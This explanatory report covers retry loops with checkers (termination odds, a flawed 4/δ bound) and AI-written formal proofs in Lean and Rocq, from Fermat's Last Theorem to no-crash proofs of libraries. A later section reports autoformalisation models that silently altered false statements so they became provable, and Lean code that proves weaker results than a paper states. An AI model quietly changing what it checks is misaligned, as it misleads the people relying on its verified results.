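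Stronger models loop far less on ordinary tasks. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that invite loops, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Loop rates ranged from 62% for a small open model to 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, a leading commercial model of 2025. On AIME problems, only one of the commercial systems tested looped at all. *Jais 3* (2026) notes that even a low rate matters for software agents that call a model many times, since one looping call can stall a whole task. Its developers added a training stage to suppress such loops.

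### How many attempts does the checker need?

A length limit ends each attempt and a time limit ends each check, so whether the loop finishes depends on the number of attempts. Let δ be the probability that an attempt produces an answer the checker accepts. This probability depends on both the model and the checker. For example, some attempts produced valid ranking functions but still failed because UAutomizer ran out of time checking them.

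If δ is the same every time and the attempts are independent, the chance that the first k all fail is (1 − δ)^k. The loop needs attempt k + 1 exactly when the first k have failed, so the average number of attempts is

1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ.

With δ = 0.5, the loop takes two attempts on average, and the chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million. With δ = 0.01, it takes 100 attempts on average, and it needs 1,375 to reduce the chance of failure to one in a million. If the assumptions hold, the chance of failing forever is zero for any fixed δ above zero, which is a convergence guarantee.

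*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to a pipeline that writes and verifies software in four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and proving the result with an automated solver. At each step the pipeline moves to the next stage with probability δ or repeats the current one with probability 1 − δ. After the fourth stage it enters a "verified" state. This process is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one and the process never leaves the final state.

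From any stage, the chain has at least a δ⁴ chance of finishing within the next four steps, so it eventually finishes with probability 1. Each stage takes 1/δ steps on average, so all four take 4/δ on average, or eight steps when δ = 0.5.

The theorem's third part, about unusually long runs, is wrong. It puts the chance of needing more than k steps below α(1 − δ)^k, where α is a specific number that depends on δ but not on k. But the pipeline is unfinished after k steps whenever fewer than four of them succeeded. For δ = 0.5 and k = 20, the chance of that is 0.13%, while the stated bound is below 0.001%. The paper's simulation also contradicts the bound. At δ = 0.5, about 1% of its runs took 17 steps or more, while under the bound, at most one in 8,000 should. The true chance shrinks roughly exponentially, but engineers who set time limits by the published formula would see many more timeouts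 than they expected.

### What the 90,000 trials tested

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached the verified state. The trials were simulations that used no language model or verification tool. For each of nine values of δ between 0.1 and 0.9, a program added up four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution, which describes the waiting time for a first success. It did this 10,000 times per value. The whole study took about 0.10 seconds of processor time.

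The averages came out close to 4/δ because 4/δ is the mean of the sum of four such numbers. The trials therefore confirm the simulation's arithmetic but could not have revealed a problem with the model of the pipeline. The paper acknowledges that it assumes a constant δ and lists tests with real language models as future work.

Another assumption is that the pipeline never moves backwards. In practice, code that compiles but fails verification may need rewriting, and the new version has to compile again. If every failure sent the pipeline back to the start, it would need four successes in a row. With δ = 0.5, that takes 30 steps on average instead of eight.

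### An average can hide the hopeless cases

Dantas and colleagues collect published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 to show that their values of δ are realistic. These rates are averages over benchmarks, so they are of little use for predicting how long the loop will run on a particular problem.

Consider a single-stage loop and a set of problems in which 90% have δ = 0.5 and 10% have δ = 0. A benchmark would report a success rate of 0.45. Applied to every problem, that figure predicts a mean of 2.2 attempts and a failure rate after 20 attempts of

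0.55²⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. The true failure rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.100001,

or 10%. The true mean waiting time is infinite, because the loop never ends on one problem in ten.

The mean number of attempts can be infinite even if every problem is solvable. If δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). This is the same formula as for the text whose end token kept getting rarer. About 5% of problems remain unsolved after 20 attempts, whereas using the average δ of 0.5 for every problem would give about one in a million. Whenever δ varies between problems, using the average underestimates the failure rate after two or more attempts, because hard problems add more failures than easy ones remove.

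δ is zero if no acceptable answer exists, for example because the statement to be proved is false or the program to be verified has a bug. It is also zero if every acceptable answer exceeds the length limit, or if top-p sampling discards a token that all of them contain. In other cases, full sampling gives every finite text some probability, so δ is above zero and the theorem's condition holds. But the condition would also hold for a program that picked tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing a given 200-token proof on each attempt. It would eventually find the proof with probability 1, but this would take far too long to be practical. A useful guarantee needs a known lower limit on δ for the problem at hand, and no general theorem provides one.

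### Do real attempts fail independently?

If a program sends the same prompt to the same model with fresh random draws, the attempts are independent by construction. Failures still cluster on some problems, because δ, the chance that an attempt succeeds, differs from one problem to the next. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early large study of repeated sampling, a model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each and 56% with up to 250 attempts. If δ had been 0.159 for every issue, fewer than 1% would have remained unsolved after 27 attempts, but 44% remained unsolved after 250.

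Each failure thus also makes it more likely that the current problem is hopeless. In the set where 10% of problems are hopeless, five failures in a row raise that probability from 10% to 78%. After 20 failures it exceeds 99.99%, and further attempts are almost certainly wasted.

With greedy decoding, a second attempt at the same prompt normally reproduces the first, so retrying adds nothing.

Attempts within one long response are not independent either. Pipis and colleagues describe a model counting the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It made a mistake with the rule for divisibility by 11, ran into a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. To study the cause, they trained small transformers on an artificial path-finding task. When the training data favoured several options about equally, small errors in learning made a model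 favour a few of them, and it tended to choose the same ones in similar decisions.

### What feedback from the checker changes

A rejection often comes with an error message or a counterexample. Including this feedback in the next prompt can raise the chance of success, as when UAutomizer's counterexample led a model to replace x − 2 with x. But it also makes each attempt depend on the earlier ones, so a single δ no longer describes the loop.

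Let δₖ be the chance that attempt k succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of never succeeding is then

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…

If every δₖ is below 1, the chance that the loop never succeeds is zero exactly when δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is infinite, which is the same condition as for tight text. Suppose failed attempts clutter the prompt and the chance of success falls from 50% to 27%, 12%, 5% and so on, like the stopping chances in Du and colleagues' example. The loop then never succeeds about 30% of the time, even though every attempt had some chance of success.

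Starting again with a clean prompt restores the guarantee if each fresh start has the same chance of success above zero, because the sum of those chances is then infinite. On the 1966 Putnam problem, fresh attempts succeeded where revisions had kept a flawed plan. Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring the success rate and clearing the prompt or raising the temperature when it drops below 0.3. This can help a loop recover from its earlier mistakes, but clearing the prompt cannot help if δ was 0 from the start.

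Feedback can also ensure that the number of untried candidates falls with each attempt, which ordinary sampling does not. If a generator chooses from a list of m candidates and never repeats a rejected one, the loop ends within m attempts. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VerIbmc, a system that begins with a search of this kind. A conventional program lists simple relations between a C program's variables and constants, and the verification tool ESBMC keeps those it can prove are loop invariants. This search solved 75 benchmark problems without a language model.

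For the rest, a model proposes more complicated invariants. ESBMC tests them, and VerIbmc splits each proposal into parts, combines the useful ones, and reports the results in the next prompt. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the full system solved 342 problems, compared with 307 when the model had to find each invariant without this help. The loop makes some progress as proven parts accumulate, but the model may never propose the part that is still missing, so VerIbmc also needs a limit.

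### What a limit on attempts guarantees

When VerIbmc reaches its limit without finding a valid invariant, it reports "unknown" and stops. Pirzada and colleagues call the method sound but incomplete. Their best configuration, which used the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved 431 of 499 problems.

The loop is guaranteed to stop if the number of attempts, the length of each attempt, and the time for each check are all limited. If the checker is also sound, the loop is totally correct for a weaker specification, which requires it to return either a right answer or "unknown". A program that always prints "unknown" also meets that specification, so the loop's practical value depends on how often it gives an answer. A result of "unknown" does not mean that no answer exists, since a program may be correct even if the model found no invariant for it.

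Developers can measure the rate of "unknown" without assuming anything about δ or the independence of attempts. They run the complete loop, limits included, on a random sample of the problems it will be used on. If it answers all of 300 such problems, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of "unknown" is below 1%, because a loop with a rate of 1% would answer all 300 only 4.9% of the time. The result applies to that mix of problems and may not hold for a harder one. It also doesn't guarantee an answer to any single problem, which matters when a physical system needs one by a deadline.

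The limits affect how many tokens a system uses. In Oladri and colleagues' experiment, an unfinished run used 10,000 tokens and a finished one about 4,100. Twist and colleagues cut reasoning short at a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. One 8-billion-parameter model had been generating about 300,000 tokens for every correct program or answer, and the best cut-off reduced this to 61,000. The researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose in advance would probably get a smaller reduction.

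A loop can make more attempts without risking a wrong result only if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get through.

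## How much AI-written mathematics and software can now be checked by machine proof?

The most reliable general-purpose checkers are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language by a person or an AI system. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known. For decades only specialists used them, and the work was slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among its landmarks Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Gonthier's proof takes about 60,000 lines of Rocq. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs more than a hundred times as long, some about pure mathematics and some about the machine code of everyday software.

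### How a proof assistant works

Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem dvd_sum (d a b : Nat) (ha : d ∣ a) (hb : d ∣ b) :
    d ∣ a + b := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha     -- a = d * m
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb     -- b = d * n
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `by` is the statement that if d divides a and d divides b, then d divides a + b, for all natural numbers d, a and b. Euclid's algorithm relies on facts of this kind. `ha` and `hb` name the two assumptions, and Lean ignores the comment after each double dash.

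The proof uses the definition of "divides". Since d divides a and b, there are numbers m and n with a = d × m and b = d × n. The last line uses m + n as the number that, multiplied by d, gives a + b. Substituting for a and b leaves d × m + d × n = d × (m + n), which is the distributive law, `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library.

These commands tell Lean how to build the actual proof, which is a longer expression in Lean's basic language. In that language every statement is a type, like "whole number" or "list" in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Here the object is a pair made up of the number m + n and a proof of the equation. A small component, the kernel, computes the object's type by fixed rules and accepts the proof if the result matches the statement. If the last line used m × n instead, the equation would be false for most numbers, and Lean would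 report an error.

A formal proof is a certificate, and every provable statement can have one. As with any certificate, its validity does not depend on whether a mathematician or a guessing language model produced it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

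### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write a version in Lean, and mathematicians expected the work to take years.

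In 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem can be stated in one line, but the proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the community library it builds on, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Much of the length is background, because the agents had to prove every result they needed that Mathlib lacked, whereas Wiles could cite a century of published work. Lean also requires even the obvious steps to be written out.

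The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could pick a statement, prove it, and leave it for others to use. Humans gave no mathematical input beyond occasional remarks about priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon.

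Checking the parts of a proof separately reduces the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model gets each one right half the time. If the model has to write all ten correctly in one go, it needs an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts at the whole proof. If the kernel checks each lemma separately and the model retries only those that fail, it needs an average of two attempts per lemma, or 20 short attempts in all. The agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days, about two a minute. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed early attempts, and those lines are as sound as the rest because Lean checked them too.

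Lean accepted the finished proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program, a comparator, confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib. Without these two checks, an agent could have relied on an unproved assumption or proved a slightly different theorem without anyone noticing. The project used about six billion output tokens, including the model's reasoning, or roughly 460 per line of proof.

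The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from a known regular series, have real part 1/2. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how Alpöge published an AI-written proof in Lean and other people rushed to check it. They could check it by running software, including a new checker that has its own correctness proof, before anyone had studied the argument the way reviewers had to study Wiles's manuscript on Fermat's Last Theorem.

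Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. The company also reports that many of its models' recent new results were formalised while the models were still working on the proofs. It does not think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can follow.

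### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Software is harder to specify than mathematics, because most programs have no precise statement of what they should do. Many do have fuzz tests, which pass an arbitrary string of bytes to some part of a program. A tool called a fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with different strings, looking for a crash. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, does this for open-source libraries.

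A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The number of different files of 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem replaced "no crash in the inputs we tried" with a claim about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarises the property roughly as follows:

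*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

Claude proved this for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

How much such a theorem proves depends on the original test. Suppose a test for a compression library compresses the input, decompresses the result, and asserts that the output equals the original input. The theorem then proves that the library never corrupts data when compressing and decompressing it this way. If the test only calls the compressor, the theorem rules out crashes, but the compressor could still produce incorrect output.

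The theorem is about the compiled program, the list of instructions that a processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. To state it, one needs a formal model of the machine, which specifies how each instruction changes the registers and memory. The proof then follows Floyd's method from 1967, with invariants attached to points in the machine code. Take a loop that reads the input byte by byte and keeps the address of the next byte in a register r. At the instruction that loads the byte, the proof needs the invariant

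start ≤ r < end,

where "end" is the first address after the input. Someone has to show that this holds when the loop is first entered and that every pass preserves it. If the programmer wrote the length test wrongly, so that r can equal "end", the proof gets stuck at exactly this point, and the stuck case describes an input that makes the program read past its buffer.

Attempts to prove the theorems exposed bugs. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A program that crashes on an allowed input cannot be proved crash-free, so in those cases only the repaired version can be proved.

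OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the same project. Nobody will read that many lines of proof, but this isn't necessary as long as the checker and the statements are right.

The 239 proofs are all successes, so they do not give a success rate. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. For those targets, a user learns as little as when a loop reaches its limit and returns "unknown".

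The machine model also limits the proofs, because it covers only a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget, a simplified version of Linux and all library code built into one file. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the risks outside the proofs. Few users run the libraries under the modelled conditions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic as noting that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". A compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the theorem about the RISC-V binary does not apply to them. Many of the bugs still occur there because they come from the shared source code.

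The same study included two proofs with much fuller specifications. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Since that description might be wrong, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the disagreements, up to about 850, were all known edge cases.

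### Messaging, Linux programs and Python

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One property, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access. Earlier proofs of these properties covered only designs or specially written code, not the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

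A person guides the agent that writes the specification, and a team of other agents then searches for proofs on its own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines, though *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million". They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of 64-bit ARM instructions. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

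Linux programs for x86, the processor type in most PCs, are even harder to verify. Many of them use glibc, the standard C library of most Linux systems, which runs a lot of start-up code before the program itself begins. Leip compares glibc's routine for comparing two strings with the one in musl, a simple library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The musl routine takes 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches. The glibc version selected on Leip's test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

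Between mid-September and the end of October 2026, Leip's team at the security firms Zellic and V12 produced a Lean proof about a run of a glibc program on an x86 processor, from launch to exit. The proof assumes that the processor is one specific model, that memory requests to the kernel always succeed, and that nothing outside the program interferes. It does not rule out the program getting stuck or crashing during start-up, so it guarantees a proper ending only for runs that get past that stage.

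Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, chose to verify source code instead. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean line by line. One function counts the items in a range of numbers. For a positive step it computes

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step,

rounded down, so the range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 has 1 + 9/3 = 4 items: 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code does this with 64-bit numbers that wrap around to zero when they grow too large, and the Lean copy has to wrap at the same point. Otherwise a proof about the copy could miss exactly the bug that matters.

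The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they prove anything about it, and a second agent reviews the result. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering 16% of CPython. The match between the copy and the C code is tested and reviewed but not proved, so these proofs give weaker assurance about the running program than proofs about a binary. The proofs were still a good way to find bugs. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

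### What the proofs cost

Formally verifying software used to take far more work than writing it. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one.

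AI has replaced most of the expert labour in these proofs with computing, but it has not made the proofs shorter. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company now guesses that agents would cut this to less than one, but nobody has repeated the work.

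Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports that an AI-written, verified compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, took over 1,700 hours of agent time, worth about $150,000 at list prices. Paradigm does not consider the compiler ready for use and expects people to find subtle gaps in the verification. The cost is small compared with that of the 20 person-years of expert labour spent on seL4, but the comparison favours the AI because seL4 was a finished system with a thoroughly reviewed specification.

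### Benchmarks of verified code

Researchers have also built benchmarks in which a model must write a program, a proof that it meets a specification, or both. Verina, released in 2025, has 189 small programming tasks in Lean that call for code, specifications and proofs. In the first tests, the best model found a valid proof on under 5% of the tasks in one try. The Vericoding benchmark, from September 2025, has more than 12,000 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 27% of those in Lean, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny.

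Much of that spread came from differences between the tools. Verus and Dafny send each proof obligation to an automated solver, which fills in many of the steps, while in Lean the model had to supply more of them.

Models improved quickly once they could run the checker, read its errors and try again. VeruSAGE-Bench contains 849 proof tasks from real systems written in Rust, and in late 2025 the best agent completed over 80% of them. The company Logical Intelligence now reports that its prover Aleph solves 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of university mathematics competition problems. These scores are a poor guide to the current limits because the proofs about Signal and Fermat's Last Theorem are far larger than any in the benchmarks.

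Specifications are harder to grade than proofs. CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, has a model turn an English description into a formal specification and compares the result with a hidden reference. According to ScienceToStartup, an agent built on Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications in 98.8% of cases, but only 81.3% passed CLEVER's stricter scoring. Part of the gap comes from ambiguous descriptions. For example, if a description calls for "the largest element" of a list but doesn't mention empty lists, two people can reasonably write different specifications. A kernel can check whether a program meets either specification, but not which one the user wanted.

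### Outputs that have no specification

The large software projects of 2026 mostly took their specifications from something that already existed: a fuzz test, a published standard, a security definition or another program. For example, the company Theorem's *lf-lean* has a tool that uses the original Rocq program to generate the specification for its Lean translation, and the tool generated 1,276 specifications automatically. When no such source exists, a person has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this step and modelling the system have replaced proof writing as the bottleneck.

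Much ordinary software depends on rules that nobody wrote down. If an online shop lets a customer use the same refund code twice, the program does not crash or touch the wrong memory, so all the no-crash theorems described above could hold for it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies such bugs, which break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of having language models look for them, and the simplest worked best. Such a search can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. A proof could show that a program never breaks a particular rule, but only once someone has stated that rule.

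Some requirements are precise but cannot be expressed directly in a given formal language. Wayne (2026) raises this problem in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. TLA+ is a language Lamport created for designing concurrent systems, and its formulas describe one sequence of states at a time, for example "at most one traffic light is ever green". A TLA+ formula cannot directly express the requirement that the average response take less than a fifth of a second, because that average is taken over many runs. Other formal languages can express averages and probabilities, but proofs in them are usually harder.

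A user interface may have no agreed requirement. Keles argues that the parts of a program close to the user depend on taste and on what people ask for, and that no single notion of correctness covers them. One can prove that every button responds, but not that the layout is clear. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype tool for reviewing AI-written code, Verus checks proofs where they are possible, tests cover some of the rest, and people judge whether the plan describes software worth having.

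Machine proof can't check most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a summary, a translation of a novel, legal advice or a diagnosis, because these have no specification that a proof assistant could use. Proof alone can't verify simple facts about the world either. When an open-source model gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a proof assistant could have rejected them only if someone had first entered the right date as an assumption.

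## What can still be wrong after a machine has checked the proof?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with new results. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models worked on each result for about three hours on average and that every paper names "OpenAI" as its author. About 290 of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

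Kevin Buzzard, who started the community project on Fermat's Last Theorem, discusses how much the Lean code adds in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks four questions about any Lean project, especially one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
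4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions when Buzzard wrote in November, though he had no reason to expect any failures. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs someone who understands the mathematics.

### Proving the wrong statement

Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles the definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. A correct version requires a, b and c to be positive.

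An error like this shows up as soon as someone tries to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus, who argue that specifications have become the bottleneck, describe an example from a test of autoformalisation, the translation by AI of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The researchers gave a translation model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's Lean version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. The false step therefore became provable, and a kernel that accepted its proof would be working correctly.

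All the specially trained translation models in that test silently corrected statements in this way, and the models that translated correct statements best did so the most. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Specifications of software have the same weakness. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a distributed database. Claude returned roughly the model in the appendix of the paper that introduced etcd's underlying protocol. That model passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. The specifications that leading AI models wrote for the benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual program.

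Checking the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading it takes a minute, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

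That evidence helps rule out some errors but not others. If a definition described the wrong sporadic group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition were so loose that it also covered groups outside the true list, the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. According to Xena, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, or 13%, have code that does not state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it proved the main theorem in these cases. Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were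 unfinished.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to a much smaller collection, the 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Every kernel accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the website went beyond what the files proved. In many of the remaining mismatches, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition was meant to represent.

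### A correct translation of a wrong proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, study written proofs instead of statements. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1, together with a wrong proof of it. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the successful check as confirmation of the written proof would have been mistaken.

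The main case that Bastounis and colleagues discuss is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that some intermediate results differ.

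One of these is an estimate for a function F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The paper solves an equation by writing F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and dividing the size of each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|. It bounds the first m derivatives of the solution, assuming bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem assumes bounds on the first m + 5.

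The paper's version follows from counting powers of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies each wave by up to |k|^m, and the division multiplies it by up to |k| more. This leaves terms of size

|k|^m × |k| / |k|^(m+4) = 1/|k|³.

In two dimensions, the number of frequencies at distance about r from zero is proportional to r, so the whole sum behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, and the extra power requires the fifth derivative. Its estimate is weaker than the paper's but sufficient for the main theorem. The calculation suggests that the paper's estimate is right too, but Lean has not checked it.

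A second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version does not, and it is proved differently. Neither bound can easily replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the blow-up theorem. But the written argument remains unconfirmed, which matters to anyone who wants to understand the result or reuse one of its lemmas. A mathematician who needs the estimate with m + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's proof of it by hand.

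The mismatch arises because the loop of generating and checking needs only a proof that Lean accepts. The AI system uses the written proof only as a guide, so it can repair mistakes or switch to an easier argument. This makes success more likely and the result no less certain, but success is then weak evidence about the original written proof.

AI can help find the differences. When Bastounis and colleagues named the two passages and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they warn that a translation from Lean back into English would also need checking for faithfulness.

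### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise as "harder than any computational problem". It is based on an example in which a textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For each polynomial p, the textbook defines n to be the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

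The remark is trivial if r exists. For example, the polynomial x₁² − n has a solution for n = 0 and n = 1 but not for n = 2, so the smallest exception is n = 2 and r is 1/3. But x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest exception. In that case r is undefined and, on their account, the remark has no faithful translation.

They prove that when k is at least 9, no program can decide for every polynomial whether r exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem would fail. Showing that a single n has no solution requires ruling out infinitely many candidates, and the program would have to determine whether there is such an n among infinitely many values. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition makes the problem harder, without limit. The slogan therefore refers to a translator that, for every text in this infinite family,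 either gives a faithful translation or correctly reports that none exists.

We can conclude little about any single statement from this impossibility proof. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out a method that is right in every case, but a person or a program may still be able to handle a particular one. A mathematician can see that Fermat's Last Theorem needs positive numbers without having a procedure that works for every possible textbook. The proof also no longer applies if the translator is allowed to answer "unknown". The difficulty in the example comes from a gap in the textbook, whose author should have proved that n exists before using it.

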